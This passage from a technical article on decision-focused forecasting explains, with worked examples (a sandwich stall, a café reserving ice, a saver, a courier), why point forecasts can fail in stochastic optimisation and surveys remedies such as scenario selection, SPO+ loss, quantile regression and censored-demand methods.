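The exception is a forecast of exactly 5 per cent, which makes every split equally good. The best split is then a plug-in decision, but so is every other split, and the saver cannot use the forecast to choose between them. Strictly, the best split is not dominated, because no other split beats it in that one scenario. The criterion works cleanly only if each scenario has a single best decision.

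| Decision maker | True optimum | Best point forecast | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station stall, cost per day | £88 | £88 | £114.80 |
| Café, cost per day | £6.50 | £10 | £10 |
| Saver, long-run growth per year | 13.2% | 5% | −0.7% |

Schutte and colleagues prove a general result that covers the saver's problem. If the cost for any known outcome always falls as the decision moves in one direction, the best decision for that outcome is at the edge of the permitted range. If the expected cost is also convex and lowest somewhere inside the range, no point forecast leads to the optimum. A saver who cared only about next year's average balance would not have this problem. The balance is linear in the return, so the mean forecast would correctly lead that saver to put everything in shares.

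### Why the one-scenario theorem does not rescue the café

The café's problem can meet the conditions of the one-scenario theorem, under which some scenario always leads to the best decision. To see this, treat a late purchase as collecting a kilo without a reservation, which costs the usual 90p plus a surcharge of £1.10. Let $b$ and $r$ be the kilos bought and reserved today, $D$ the demand, $u$ the kilos collected tomorrow and $v$ the kilos collected without a reservation. The two requirements are

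$$b + u - s = D, \qquad -r + u + t - v = 0,$$

where $s$ is the ice left over and $t$ is the part of the reservation that the café does not use. The uncertain demand is on the right of the first equation, and the right side of the second is always zero.

The theorem's scenario consists of the two right-hand sides that the best decision meets without corrections. With $b = 0$ and $r = 10$, these are 0 and −10, and planning for them leads to the right decision. Demand is zero, so the café buys nothing. With −10 in the second equation, the café would pay the surcharge on each of 10 kilos unless it had reserved them, so it reserves all 10 at 20p each.

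But the zero in the second equation is a known constant. It expresses the rule that the café must pay the surcharge to collect more than it has reserved, and no demand forecast can change that rule. The optimal scenario would have to replace the zero with −10. The van's capacity in the example of the two shops was also a constant, but restoring its real value did not change the plan. Here, restoring the zero leaves a forecast of no demand, so the café reserves nothing.

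### Stable plans that are wrong

Planners often use sensitivity analysis, solving a problem with their best guesses and then varying the guesses to see whether the plan changes. If the plan stays the same over a wide range, they usually consider it fairly safe. Wallace (2000) questions this practice in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. The café's plan would pass the test easily, because no demand forecast, however high or low, leads the café to make a reservation.

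Wallace gives simple examples in which no single scenario leads to the best decision. *Forecasting Outside the Box* explains that these examples are consistent with the one-scenario theorem because the theorem covers none of them. It would cover one if it allowed corrections that are either free or infinitely costly.

A variation on the village example from the previous section has corrections of this kind. Suppose the village needs 10 units of power by day and 10 by night, and cannot do without either. A solar panel costs 90p and supplies one unit, only by day. A wind turbine costs £1 and supplies one unit, only by night. The village needs 10 of each, which cost £19 in total. A plan made for a typical day would include only panels, and a plan made for a typical night would include only turbines, so either plan would leave the village without power half the time.

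However, a point forecast can sometimes suffice even when some decisions can wait until the outcome is known. Higle and Wallace (2003), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*, describe a furniture company that buys timber and labour before it knows demand and decides what to make afterwards. A desk earns a profit of 17.60 dollars and a table 12.20 dollars, while a chair loses 60 cents. Demand is low, medium or high with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Because chairs lose money, the company's plan contains none, whatever demand it forecasts.

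The best plan does include chairs. The company buys enough timber and labour for 80 desks and 110 tables. When demand is low, it can sell only 50 desks and 20 tables, so it uses the leftover timber and labour to make 200 chairs, which recover much of the cost. The expected profit is 1,730 dollars. If the company bought for the mean demand of 150 desks and 125 tables, its plan would show a profit of 4,165 dollars, but the company would earn 1,545 on average, even after making chairs from its leftovers. *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* gives conditions under which a plan based on the mean shows the true minimum cost, and bounds for when it does not.

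A forecast of 80 desks and 110 tables leads to exactly the right purchase, even though the resulting plan contains no chairs. The company would buy the same timber for some demand known in advance, and making chairs is only a better way to use that timber later. Nobody would buy a reservation if demand were known in advance, because a reservation is only useful for postponing a choice.

### Planning with a few scenarios

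If one scenario is not enough, the planner can use several and minimise their average cost. Two are enough for the café. If it treats demands of zero and 10 kilos as equally likely, it will reserve. In larger problems, planners usually draw a random sample of scenarios, but a large sample makes the problem slow to solve. (Problems with many periods use scenarios that branch over time, called scenario trees.)

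A few scenarios can lead to as good a decision as many if the planner chooses them for the decision they produce. For the saver, two equally likely returns, a loss of 45 per cent and a gain of 107 per cent, lead to the best split. A more obvious pair, the returns that divide the distribution into thirds, does much worse. These are a loss of 10 per cent and a gain of 80 per cent, and they lead the saver to put everything in shares, because the average gain is large and neither scenario includes a severe loss.

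Keutchayan, Ortmann and Rei (*Problem-Driven Scenario Clustering in Stochastic Optimization*, 2021) choose scenarios by comparing their costs. If two scenarios give the same cost for every decision, one of them can replace both, however different they look. One scenario can also replace a group if, for every decision, its cost equals the group's average cost.

The café shows why this has to hold for every decision. A demand of 5 kilos gives the right average cost for buying 10 kilos, for reserving 10 kilos and for waiting. But it gives a cost of £5 for buying 5 kilos, when the average is £10, so the café buys 5 kilos.

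Keutchayan and colleagues' algorithm groups scenarios with similar costs and picks a representative for each group. In tests on a network design problem and a facility location problem, it led to better decisions than random sampling and three standard clustering methods. In the location problem, it was the only method that found near-optimal decisions with a single scenario.

Two-stage stochastic programming starts from a known list of scenarios. In *Contextual Scenario Generation for Two-Stage Stochastic Programming*, Islip, Kwon and colleagues (2025) train a model that turns observable information directly into a small set of scenarios, so that a factory can replan quickly when conditions change. One version makes the scenarios resemble the distribution of outcomes. The other makes them lead to cheap decisions, using a second model that estimates the cost of any set of scenarios. Training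 against this estimate often settles on scenarios for which the estimated cost is wrong, a problem they call loss error maximization.

As a scenario changes gradually, the decision often stays the same and then jumps, so small changes give the training algorithm little to learn from. *Boiling Down Uncertainty* (Hemmati Golsefidi and Pisinger, 2026) uses the prices of the constraints, as in the proof of the one-scenario theorem, to choose directions in which to vary the scenarios. It uses a rule of thumb when those prices are unavailable. On six families of problems, the price-based version reduced the average gap by three-quarters compared with an earlier method that varied the scenarios without such guidance. On the two families with the most whole-number decisions, the small sets of scenarios usually led to better decisions than an exact solver found in two hours, and took a fifth of the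 time.

### Forecasting the decision itself

The other remedy is to stop forecasting the outcome. Schutte and colleagues train a model to issue a proposed decision $d$, and the planning software then picks the permitted decision closest to it:

$$\min_{w} \; \lVert w - d \rVert^2.$$

For the saver, $d$ would be 46.5 per cent in the bank, and for the café it would be to buy nothing and reserve 10 kilos. Some $d$ always leads to the optimum, because the permitted decision closest to the optimum is the optimum itself. The software is still useful because it enforces the constraints, such as a budget or a rule that a delivery route must return to the depot.

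At the station stall, the demand forecast and the proposed decision are the same number, 140 sandwiches. For the café, they are different kinds of quantity, and nobody can work out the weather or how much ice people will want from a proposed reservation. The software also no longer uses any prices, so if the supplier doubled the reservation fee, the plan would stay the same until someone retrained the model.

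### Three experiments

Schutte and colleagues tested these remedies on three problems, which they had adapted so that a single scenario would not be enough. The results therefore show how large the loss is in such problems, but not how common they are.

The first was the saver's problem with a bank account and ten randomly chosen securities, using market data. In the second, a buyer chose among 25 packages, each containing some of five items, before knowing how many of each item would be needed. The buyer could return single-item packages for 80 per cent of their price, and each item the buyer later lacked cost five times as much as the most expensive package containing it.

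In the third, a delivery firm planned a route before knowing which of 10 customers would need a visit. Missing a customer who needed one cost five times the price of a round trip. The firm could also book separate trips to individual customers and cancel them without charge. If the firm knew who needed a visit, it would never book a separate trip, because one route would be cheaper, so this option is dominated, like the café's reservation.

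They trained neural networks on each problem and repeated every test ten times with different random choices. The table gives the average regret on new data, in percentage points for the portfolio and cost for the other two. Dashes mark combinations they did not report. As with the baker, even the best possible decisions would have some regret.

| Method | Portfolio | Packages | Delivery route |
|---|---|---|---|
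| Accuracy-trained point forecast | 1.75 | 579.2 | 143.2 |
| The same forecast with 16 scenarios built from past errors | 1.92 | 338.4 | 38.8 |
| Decision-focused point forecast | 2.96 | 278.5 | 55.5 |
| 2 learned scenarios | 2.35 | 188.0 | 34.3 |
| 8 learned scenarios | 2.24 | – | 12.8 |
| 16 learned scenarios | 2.05 | – | – |
| Forecast of the decision | 1.70 | 202.7 | 23.9 |

In the package problem, two learned scenarios reduced regret by about a third compared with the decision-focused point forecast. In the delivery problem, eight learned scenarios reduced it by more than three-quarters. An ordinary forecast without decision-focused training, combined with 16 scenarios built from its past errors, also had lower regret in the delivery problem than the decision-focused point forecast.

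The portfolio results are weaker evidence. In principle, the best point forecast can do no worse than the mean, but the decision-focused forecast had much higher regret than the accuracy-trained one. Schutte and colleagues report that it did not learn at all, mainly because small changes in the forecast did not change the decision. Its poor result therefore comes from a failure of training as well as the limits of a single number. The forecast of the decision did best, but only slightly better than the accuracy-trained forecast.

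More scenarios also take longer to train. In the delivery problem, training took 36 minutes for the decision-focused point forecast, 90 minutes for eight scenarios and 22 minutes for the forecast of the decision. In the package problem, two scenarios took about 10 hours instead of 7, and eight would have taken about 30. Learned scenarios can also end up so close together that they act as one. In the portfolio problem, two scenarios did worse when the initial predictions were in a narrow range, so Schutte and colleagues widened the range.

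## Estimating a decision-focused forecast from data

Most of the examples so far gave the forecaster the probability of every outcome, but a real forecaster has only past records. Suppose the owner of the station stall has records for four days. On two ordinary days, 60 and 100 customers wanted a sandwich. On two days when the railway had warned of disruption the evening before, 100 and 180 did. Four days are far too few for a useful forecast, but they keep the calculations easy to check by hand.

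Let the forecast be $a + bx$, where $x$ is 1 after a warning and 0 otherwise. Least squares gives the mean for each kind of day, 80 without a warning and 140 with one, so $a = 80$ and $b = 60$. At £6 for each sandwich short and £1 for each left over, ordering those amounts would have cost £105 a day on average. To do better, the owner could fit the 6/7-quantile directly, estimate the whole distribution and read the quantile off it, or fit the forecast to minimise the cost of the resulting orders.

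### Fitting the quantile directly

Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. It chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise the average pinball loss over the past observations. The 6/7-quantile of two equally likely demands is the higher one, so the best order is 100 on an ordinary day and 180 after a warning. The fit is therefore $a = 100$ and $b = 80$, and the average cost falls from £105 to £30.

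Ban and Rudin applied the same idea to inventory as the feature-based newsvendor, in which the order is a linear function of whatever the owner can observe beforehand. With observable information $x_i$ and demand $y_i$ on day $i$, the fit solves

$$\min_{a,\,b} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ c_u\,(y_i - a - b^\top x_i)^+ + c_o\,(a + b^\top x_i - y_i)^+ \right].$$

Cristian and colleagues note that this is a linear program. Each past day gets one variable for its shortage and one for its leftovers, so a standard solver finds the exact optimum. But a linear rule cannot represent a more complicated link between the information and the best order.

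*Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) describes when the quantile fit differs from least squares only by a constant. If demand is a linear function of $x$ plus noise that is independent of $x$, both methods estimate the same slope, and the quantile fit adds the 6/7-quantile of the noise to the intercept. The stall does not meet this condition because its demand varies by 20 either side of its mean on ordinary days and by 40 after a warning. The slope is therefore 60 with least squares and 80 with the quantile fit.

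### Estimating the distribution first

The owner could instead estimate the whole distribution of tomorrow's demand and then choose the order with the lowest expected cost. *Forecasting Outside the Box* describes two common ways of doing this. One is the nearest-neighbour method, which picks the past days most like tomorrow and treats their demands as equally likely. With two neighbours, it gives orders of 100 and 180 for the stall, the same as quantile regression.

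The other method starts from the least-squares forecast and adds each of its past errors to tomorrow's forecast. The stall's errors were −20, 20, −40 and 40, so an ordinary day's possible demands are 40, 60, 100 and 120, and the 6/7-quantile is 120. After a warning, the quantile is 180. These orders would have cost an average of £40 a day over the four recorded days. Pooling the errors gives twice as many observations for each kind of day, which helps if the spread is the same on both. Here the spread seems to differ, and the order for ordinary days is too high.

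A distribution is also easier to reuse. If the price of a sandwich changed, the owner would read a different quantile off the same distribution, whereas a quantile regression would need refitting. But estimating a distribution takes more data than estimating one quantile, unless the forecaster assumes the distribution's shape.

This matters most when the critical fractile is high. With 100 past days, only about one observation lies above the 0.99-quantile. The standard error of a quantile estimated from $n$ observations is roughly

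$$\frac{1}{f(q)} \sqrt{\frac{\tau (1 - \tau)}{n}},$$

where $f(q)$ is the density of demand at the quantile. Suppose demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. After 100 days, the standard error is about 2.5 units for the median, 3.1 for the 6/7-quantile and 7.5 for the 0.99-quantile. A forecaster who knew that the shape was a bell curve could estimate its mean and standard deviation and calculate the 0.99-quantile from them, with a standard error of about 3.9.

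More data cannot correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the demand distribution. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the baker's rye loaf demand leads to an order of 16 loaves instead of 14, which costs £1 a day more however many years of records the baker has.

### Fitting to the cost of decisions

For the two shops with a van, the best forecast depends on the van as well as on demand, and no formula like 6/7 gives it. The forecaster can then fit the forecasting model to the cost of the plans it leads to. Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues (2021), in *Application-Driven Learning*, write this as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation inside another:

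$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} G_a\big(z^*(\hat{y}_n),\, y_n\big), \qquad \hat{y}_n = \Psi(\theta, x_n), \qquad z^*(\hat{y}_n) = \arg\min_{z \in Z} G_p(z, \hat{y}_n).$$

The forecasting model $\Psi$ turns the observable information $x_n$ into a forecast $\hat{y}_n$, and $\theta$ contains its adjustable parameters, such as $a$ and $b$. The inner problem finds the plug-in decision for that forecast. The outer problem chooses the $\theta$ whose decisions would have cost least given the real outcomes $y_n$. The planning cost $G_p$ can differ from the real cost $G_a$ because planning software often simplifies the system it schedules. The fit then allows for those simplifications too.

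In one example, a power plant generates at 10 dollars a megawatt-hour, demand is equally likely to be 0 or 2 megawatt-hours, and each missing megawatt-hour costs 100 dollars. The least-squares forecast of 1 leads to an average cost of 60 dollars. Raising the forecast to 1.1 lowers the cost to 56 dollars, and the best forecast, 2, lowers it to 20 dollars.

For each trial value of $\theta$, the fitting algorithm forecasts every past outcome, finds the best plan for each forecast and calculates what that plan would have cost given the real outcome. It averages these costs, chooses a new trial value and repeats until the average stops falling. Dias Garcia and colleagues choose the new values with the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only the average cost at each trial value, not its slope. The method keeps one more trial value than there are parameters, so for two parameters the trial values form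 a triangle. At each step it tries to replace the worst one with a point on the opposite side of the others.

Here is one step for the stall, starting from least squares:

| Trial | $a$ | $b$ | Order, ordinary day | Order, after a warning | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 80 | 60 | 80 | 140 | £105 |
| Larger $a$ | 100 | 60 | 100 | 160 | £55 |
| Larger $b$ | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 | £80 |
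| Reflection | 100 | 80 | 100 | 180 | £30 |
| Expansion | 110 | 90 | 110 | 200 | £45 |

In the second trial, the loop orders 100 sandwiches on each of the two ordinary days, which leaves 40 over on one day and none on the other. It orders 160 on each of the remaining two days, which leaves 60 over on one and is 20 short on the other. These errors cost £40, £60 and £120, for a total of £220 over four days, or £55 a day.

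Least squares is the worst of the three starting trials. The midpoint of the other two is (90, 70), and reflecting (80, 60) through it gives (100, 80), with a cost of £30. Since this beats every trial so far, the method tries a point twice as far from the midpoint, (110, 90). That costs £45, so the method keeps (100, 80) and drops least squares. If the reflection had been poor, the method would have tried a point closer to the midpoint.

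One step happened to reach the quantile-regression answer, which is the optimum for these four days. A newsvendor does not need the loop, because the linear program finds the same answer directly. The loop is useful when finding a plan requires a solver. Starting from least squares guarantees that the final cost on the past data is no higher than the least-squares cost, but the search can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest overall.

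Linear planning problems also have an exact method. Instead of minimising cost directly, it requires that the plan meet its constraints, that the prices from the dual problem meet theirs, and that the plan's cost equal the dual objective. Only a cheapest plan satisfies all three conditions. This gives a single optimisation problem over $\theta$, the plans and the prices, but it is hard to solve because it multiplies unknown parameters by unknown prices. Dias Garcia and colleagues remove these products with binary variables, which guarantees the best $\theta$ but takes too long for large systems.

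### Why gradients vanish

Nelder–Mead works with a handful of parameters, but a neural network can have millions. Such networks are trained using the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, which shows the direction in which to adjust all of them at once. The gradient is informative for a newsvendor because the order moves one for one with the forecast, so forecasting one more sandwich saves £6 if demand is higher and wastes £1 if it is lower.

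The gradient of the regret is no help when the forecast is an objective coefficient in a linear program. Suppose the courier from an earlier section forecasts 30 minutes for the motorway, which really takes 40, while the back road takes its usual 34. The courier takes the motorway and has a regret of 6 minutes. Any forecast below 34 leads to the same route and the same regret. Above 34, the courier takes the back road and the regret drops to zero. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

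Larger linear programs behave the same way, because some corner of the set of permitted decisions is always optimal. Each corner remains the best choice for a region of cost forecasts, and Liu describes the regret as constant inside each region, with possible jumps at the boundaries. The problem is less severe when the forecast is a requirement, such as demand, because the plan then usually changes gradually with the forecast. The plan can still stay the same over some ranges of the forecast, for example once a shop is full.

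### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, study problems in which the decision $w$ has a linear cost $c^\top w$ and only the cost vector $c$ is uncertain. Write $w^*(c)$ for the best decision under $c$ and $z^*(c)$ for its cost. The regret from acting on a forecast $\hat{c}$, which they call the SPO loss, is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - z^*(c).$$

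If several decisions tie under the forecast, regret is calculated from the one with the highest real cost. Without this rule, a forecast of zero for every cost would make all decisions tie and could have a regret of zero.

They replace the regret with an upper bound that has a useful slope. For any decision $w$ that is optimal under the forecast, $\hat{c}^\top w = z^*(\hat{c})$, so subtracting $2\hat{c}^\top w$ from the real cost and adding $2z^*(\hat{c})$ changes nothing. The loss can only rise if $w$ may then be any permitted decision, and it can only rise again if $\hat{c}^\top w^*(c)$ replaces $z^*(\hat{c})$, because $w^*(c)$ cannot beat the best decision under $\hat{c}$. The result is the SPO+ loss,

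$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = \max_{w \in S} \left\{ (c - 2\hat{c})^\top w \right\} + 2\hat{c}^\top w^*(c) - z^*(c),$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted decisions. It is convex in the forecast, and one of its slopes (a subgradient, where there is a kink) is

$$2\,\big[\,w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat{c} - c)\,\big].$$

In the courier example, suppose the back-road forecast is 34 minutes and the motorway forecast is $m$. On the day when the motorway takes 40 minutes, the SPO+ loss is $74 - 2m$ if $m$ is below 37 and zero otherwise. At $m = 30$, the loss is 14 and the regret is 6. Each minute added to the motorway forecast reduces the loss by 2 until it reaches zero, so training raises the forecast past 34, where the route changes, to 37.

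The contrastive loss, a simpler alternative, is the forecast cost of the decision that turned out best minus that of the plug-in decision. For the courier, it is $34 - m$ when $m$ is below 34 and zero when $m$ is above, so training stops as soon as the two routes tie. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025) show in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* that forecasts fitted with SPO+ can be disturbed more before the decision changes.

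The SPO+ loss is an upper bound on the regret, so the forecast that minimizes its expected value may not minimize expected regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, under three main conditions, the forecast with the lowest expected SPO+ loss is the mean cost vector, which also minimizes expected regret. The costs must have a density that is positive everywhere, their distribution must be symmetric about its mean, and a single decision must be best for the mean. Least squares also gives the mean, but doesn't require symmetry.

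The courier's motorway breaks the symmetry condition. It takes 30 minutes on nine days in ten and 90 on the tenth, so its mean is 36 and the back road is better. The expected SPO+ loss is

$$0.9 \max(0,\, 2m - 64) + 0.1 \max(0,\, 124 - 2m),$$

which is lowest at $m = 32$. A courier with that forecast would take the motorway every day and lose 2 minutes a trip on average. A rare long delay moves the mean much more than it moves the SPO+ forecast.

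If the forecasting model and the constraints are linear, a single linear program can minimise the SPO+ loss over all past observations. For other problems, subgradient descent can train the model. It requires only a solver for the original decision problem, even if the decisions must be whole numbers.

### Smoothing, random forecasts and learned solvers

Another remedy is to change the decision problem during training so that the decision moves gradually. The usual way is to add a small multiple $\mu$ of the squared size of the decision to its cost. If the courier could split trips between the two routes, the share sent by motorway would be

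$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{34 - m}{4\mu},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. With $\mu = 5$, a forecast of 30 sends 70 per cent of trips by motorway and a forecast of 31 sends 65 per cent, so the slope is no longer zero. With $\mu = 1$, the share changes only for forecasts between 32 and 36, and at 30 the slope is still zero.

Mandi and colleagues show that this flaw is general. Practitioners keep $\mu$ small to avoid distorting the real problem, but the regret then stays constant over large regions. They recommend minimising a loss such as SPO+ even when the smoothed problem has a gradient. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) lists other smoothing methods, including logarithmic barriers and entropy penalties, but instead blends the gradients of the prediction error and the decision loss.

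Score-function gradients leave the decision problem alone and make the forecast random during training. *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025) cites them among earlier methods. Instead of one number, the model issues a distribution $p_\theta$ from which the computer draws trial forecasts. With $R(m)$ as the regret from forecast $m$, the slope of the average regret is

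$$\nabla_\theta\, E\,[R(m)] = E\,[\,R(m)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(m)\,].$$

Suppose the courier's trial forecasts follow a bell curve centred on 30 with a standard deviation of 4. About 16 per cent are above 34 and lead to no regret, so the average regret is 5.05 minutes. Moving the centre to 31 lowers it to 4.64. The formula estimates this slope from the regrets alone, so it works even when the solver is not differentiable. However, the estimates are noisy, and each trial forecast requires solving the decision problem again.

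Solving the decision problem repeatedly often takes up most of the training time. Training on a thousand past observations for a hundred passes means solving it 100,000 times. Dias Garcia and colleagues solve the problem for different observations in parallel and start each solution from the previous one, so the solver often needs only a few steps. Others drop the whole-number requirement during training, or store earlier solutions and pick the one with the lowest cost under each new forecast.

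A learned solver is a neural network that replaces the exact solver. Cristian and colleagues train a network called ProjectNet to approximate the best decision. It moves the decision towards a lower cost, then projects it onto one simple constraint after another so that the result nearly satisfies them all. They report that training took between a tenth and a half as long as with other methods of the same accuracy. Mandi and colleagues used a different fast approximation, DYS-Net, which often reduced training time by a factor of three. Liu warns that a learned solver's errors feed back into the training of the forecast.

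### What the fitted forecast converges to

Dias Garcia and colleagues prove that, as the number of past observations grows, the fitted $\theta$ approaches the set of parameters that give the chosen forecasting model its lowest expected cost. The proof assumes that each forecast leads to a single best plan and that the forecast varies continuously with its inputs and parameters. The observations can be independent or form a time series whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. The result applies to the best possible fit, which a local search such as Nelder–Mead may not find.

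The limit need not be a familiar statistic. For the stall it is the 6/7-quantile, if the model can represent it, but for the courier any motorway forecast on the correct side of 34 is as good as any other. Multiplying both of the courier's forecasts by ten would not change the route, so a forecast fitted to regret alone may have no meaning as a driving time.

Fitting to cost cannot find the best forecast if the model cannot represent it. If the stall's four equally likely days were the whole distribution, a model that ignored the warnings would issue the same number every day. The best such number is 180, which costs £70 on average, while the best forecast that uses the warnings costs £30. Even so, the single number fitted to cost beats the least-squares forecast that uses the warnings, which costs £105.

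*Forecasting Outside the Box* bounds the loss for two-stage linear problems that have an optimal scenario. If some version of the model stays within a distance $\delta$ of an optimal scenario for every value of the observable information, then in the limit the fitted forecast costs at most $K\delta$ more than the optimum, where $K$ depends only on the costs and constraints of the decision problem. A richer model can make $\delta$ smaller, but it cannot help if no optimal scenario exists. The café that could reserve ice would still pay £10 instead of £6.50, however flexible its demand forecast.

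Richer models also need more data. One model in that paper uses a decision tree to sort past observations into groups and fits a separate linear forecast to the cost in each group, so each extra group leaves fewer observations per forecast. The stall already has only two days in each group.

Fitting to cost helps most clearly when the model cannot represent the true relationship, as in the earlier example of the traveller choosing between two routes. Liu points out that if the model can represent it, fitting to accuracy may need less data. Regret discards much of the information in the records. For example, when the motorway takes 40 minutes, forecasts of 10 and 33 minutes have the same regret but very different squared errors.

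The same reasoning applies to collecting new data. Liu notes that the traveller should switch routes at a weather reading near 1, so observations with readings between 0 and 2 are the most useful. Observations above 4 mainly improve the forecast where the choice of route is already clear.

### Sales that hide demand

All these methods need records of past demand, but sales records omit any demand a shop could not meet, as in the earlier example of the stall that always made 100 sandwiches.

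The Kaplan–Meier method corrects for this by using the days with more stock. Suppose the stall made 100 sandwiches on six days and 140 on four. On the days with 100, it sold 60 once and 80 twice, and ran out three times. On the days with 140, it sold 80 once and 120 twice, and ran out once. Treating sales as demand gives a 6/7-quantile of 120.

Each of the ten days starts with a probability of 0.1. On the three days when the stall ran out at 100, demand was higher by an unknown amount, so the method divides their combined probability of 0.3 equally among the three days with known demand above 100. Each of those now has a probability of 0.2. Demand is therefore at most 120 with probability 0.8 and above 140 with probability 0.2. Since 6/7 is more than 0.8, the 6/7-quantile is above 140, the most the stall has ever stocked, but we cannot tell from the records how far above.

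Kumar and Mouchtaki calculated the gains from a few days of ample stock exactly, whereas earlier results mostly gave bounds or described what happens with unlimited data. Their method computes the worst-case regret over all demand distributions with a known maximum, for any number of past days. The size of the calculation depends on how many different stock levels the shop has tried, not on the number of days. Without any days of ample stock, the worst-case regret of Kaplan–Meier stops improving after a few tens of observations.

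They also used the calculation to design a new ordering policy, which picks the order quantity at random from past sales figures and the lowest and highest possible demands, with probabilities chosen by a linear program. The table gives the policy's worst-case regret with 50 past days of data, as a percentage of Kaplan–Meier's regret. The last column gives the lowest percentage that any policy could reach even if it knew the demand on all 50 days.

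| Days of ample stock | New policy | Lower limit with full demand data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9% | 22.3% |
| 1 | 53.7% | 29.1% |
| 2 | 41.9% | 36.6% |
| 5 | 60.1% | 57.1% |

The percentages in the last row are higher because Kaplan–Meier does much better with five days of ample stock. In that case the new policy is only about 5 per cent above the limit, so recovering the hidden sales of the other 45 days could improve its worst case only slightly.

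### Choosing the explanatory variables

The variables most useful for predicting demand accurately may not be the most useful for the decision. Suppose demand is 90 or 110 on Mondays and 40 or 160 on Fridays, with equal probability. The mean is 100 on both days, so a least-squares fit would gain nothing from the day of the week. The 6/7-quantile is 110 on Mondays and 160 on Fridays, so the stall's owner needs to know the day.

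Yuan and Wang fit the feature-based newsvendor with a fixed limit on the number of variables, which makes the rule easier to understand and saves the cost of collecting data that adds little. They prove that finding the best set of variables is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. There are about 30 million ways to choose 10 variables out of 30.

For medium-sized problems, a solver finds the exact answer by making a yes-or-no choice for each candidate variable. For larger ones, it first solves an easier version in which it can include a variable in part. Each fraction then becomes the probability of choosing that variable, so the final selection can exceed the limit on the number of variables. If demand is linear and only a few variables matter, the error of the exact fit depends mainly on how many matter, not on how many candidates there are.

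## Measured gains and losses against accuracy-trained forecasts

Over the station stall's four days of records, the forecast fitted to cost led to an average cost of £30 a day, compared with £105 for the least-squares forecast. Both forecasts were fitted and scored on the same four days, so these figures are a poor guide to costs on the fifth day. A fair test scores forecasts on data not used to fit them. In a 2022 review of the field, Abolghasemi found a general lack of empirical and theoretical results on whether more accurate forecasts lead to better decisions.

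The stall's whole saving came from replacing the mean with the 6/7-quantile. Its model had a separate number for each of the two kinds of day, so least squares already gave the right mean for both.

Fitting a model to decision cost can also help when the statistic stays the same but the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. In the earlier traveller example, a straight line that fitted the data worse led to better routes because its errors fell at weather readings where they did no harm.

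A more flexible model removes this gain, because a least-squares curve that follows the true costs also leads the traveller to switch routes at the right reading. But a more flexible model does not help a stall that orders the mean demand. To separate the two gains, an experiment needs a method that keeps the least-squares fit and corrects only the statistic, for example by adding past errors to the forecast and planning for all the resulting scenarios.

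### Thirty clients and twelve locations

*Forecasting Outside the Box* tests such a method. In the first problem, a firm orders 20 kinds of resource before it knows the demand of 30 clients, then allocates what it has and pays a penalty for unmet demand. The second is the shipment problem with 5 warehouses and 12 locations.

The paper simulated demand from three observable variables, each raised to a power of 0.5, 1 or 2, plus random noise. A straight line is exactly right when the power is 1, nearly right at 0.5 and badly wrong at 2. Each method was fitted to 100, 1,000 or 10,000 observations. To score a method, the paper drew 30 new sets of observable values, simulated 1,000 demands for each, and compared the cost of the method's plan with that of the best plan for those demands.

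The table gives the rankings for the resource problem. The decision-focused tree is a decision tree with a separate cost-fitted line in each group.

| Method | Scenarios in the plan | Power of 0.5 or 1 | Power of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused line | One | Among the best, even with 100 observations | Behind the ordinary tree once data are plentiful |
| Decision-focused tree | One | Among the best, even with 100 observations | Among the best |
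| Least-squares line plus past errors | Many | Among the best, even with 100 observations | Behind the ordinary tree once data are plentiful |
| Nearest neighbours | Many | Improves as data grow | Among the best |
| Least-squares line | One | Much worse | Similar to the decision-focused line once data are plentiful |
| Ordinary tree (group averages) | One | Much worse | Ahead of all three straight-line methods once data are plentiful |
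| All past demands, ignoring the observable variables | Many | Poor | Poor |

When the power is 1, the least-squares line is the right model of mean demand but still does much worse than the best methods. The problem is that it forecasts the mean, since it does as well as the forecasts fitted to cost once its past errors are added to it to form demand scenarios. Pooling past errors this way assumes that the noise has the same spread whatever the observable variables are, which is true in this simulation.

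At a power of 2 and with plenty of data, a straight line fitted to cost did about as well as one fitted by least squares, and both did worse than methods that divide the observations into groups. A better model helped more than a better objective because a straight line has little freedom in where its errors fall when all 30 clients' demands are nonlinear.

The shipment results were similar, except that least squares and the ordinary tree did much worse than the other methods even at a power of 2. The decision-focused tree almost never did worse than another method at any sample size, and it did best at a power of 2. It plans with a single scenario, so this is good evidence that the one-scenario theorem can work in practice. The paper presents the experiments as a proof of concept and does not claim that the method is superior.

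### Bikes in San Francisco

The third test used real trip data from about 730 days between August 2013 and August 2015, on a San Francisco system with 350 bikes and 34 stations. The forecasts could use six variables, including rainfall, wind direction and whether it was a working day. The test allowed fractional numbers of bikes. Each method's cost is an average over ten random splits of the data, with 80% of the days used for fitting and 20% for testing.

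Five of the seven methods performed about equally well, including plain least squares and the ordinary tree. Nearest neighbours and the method that ignores the observable variables were clearly worse. The differences were small, with all average costs between roughly 270 and 285.

*Forecasting Outside the Box* suggests that 730 days were too few for some of the methods to show their strengths. The way the paper built the forecasts probably mattered too. Each method predicted only the total number of trips in the system, which a fixed table of proportions then divided among the stations. The methods therefore could not raise the forecast for one station while lowering it for another, as a planner would want if an empty station near an office costs more than an empty one in a park.

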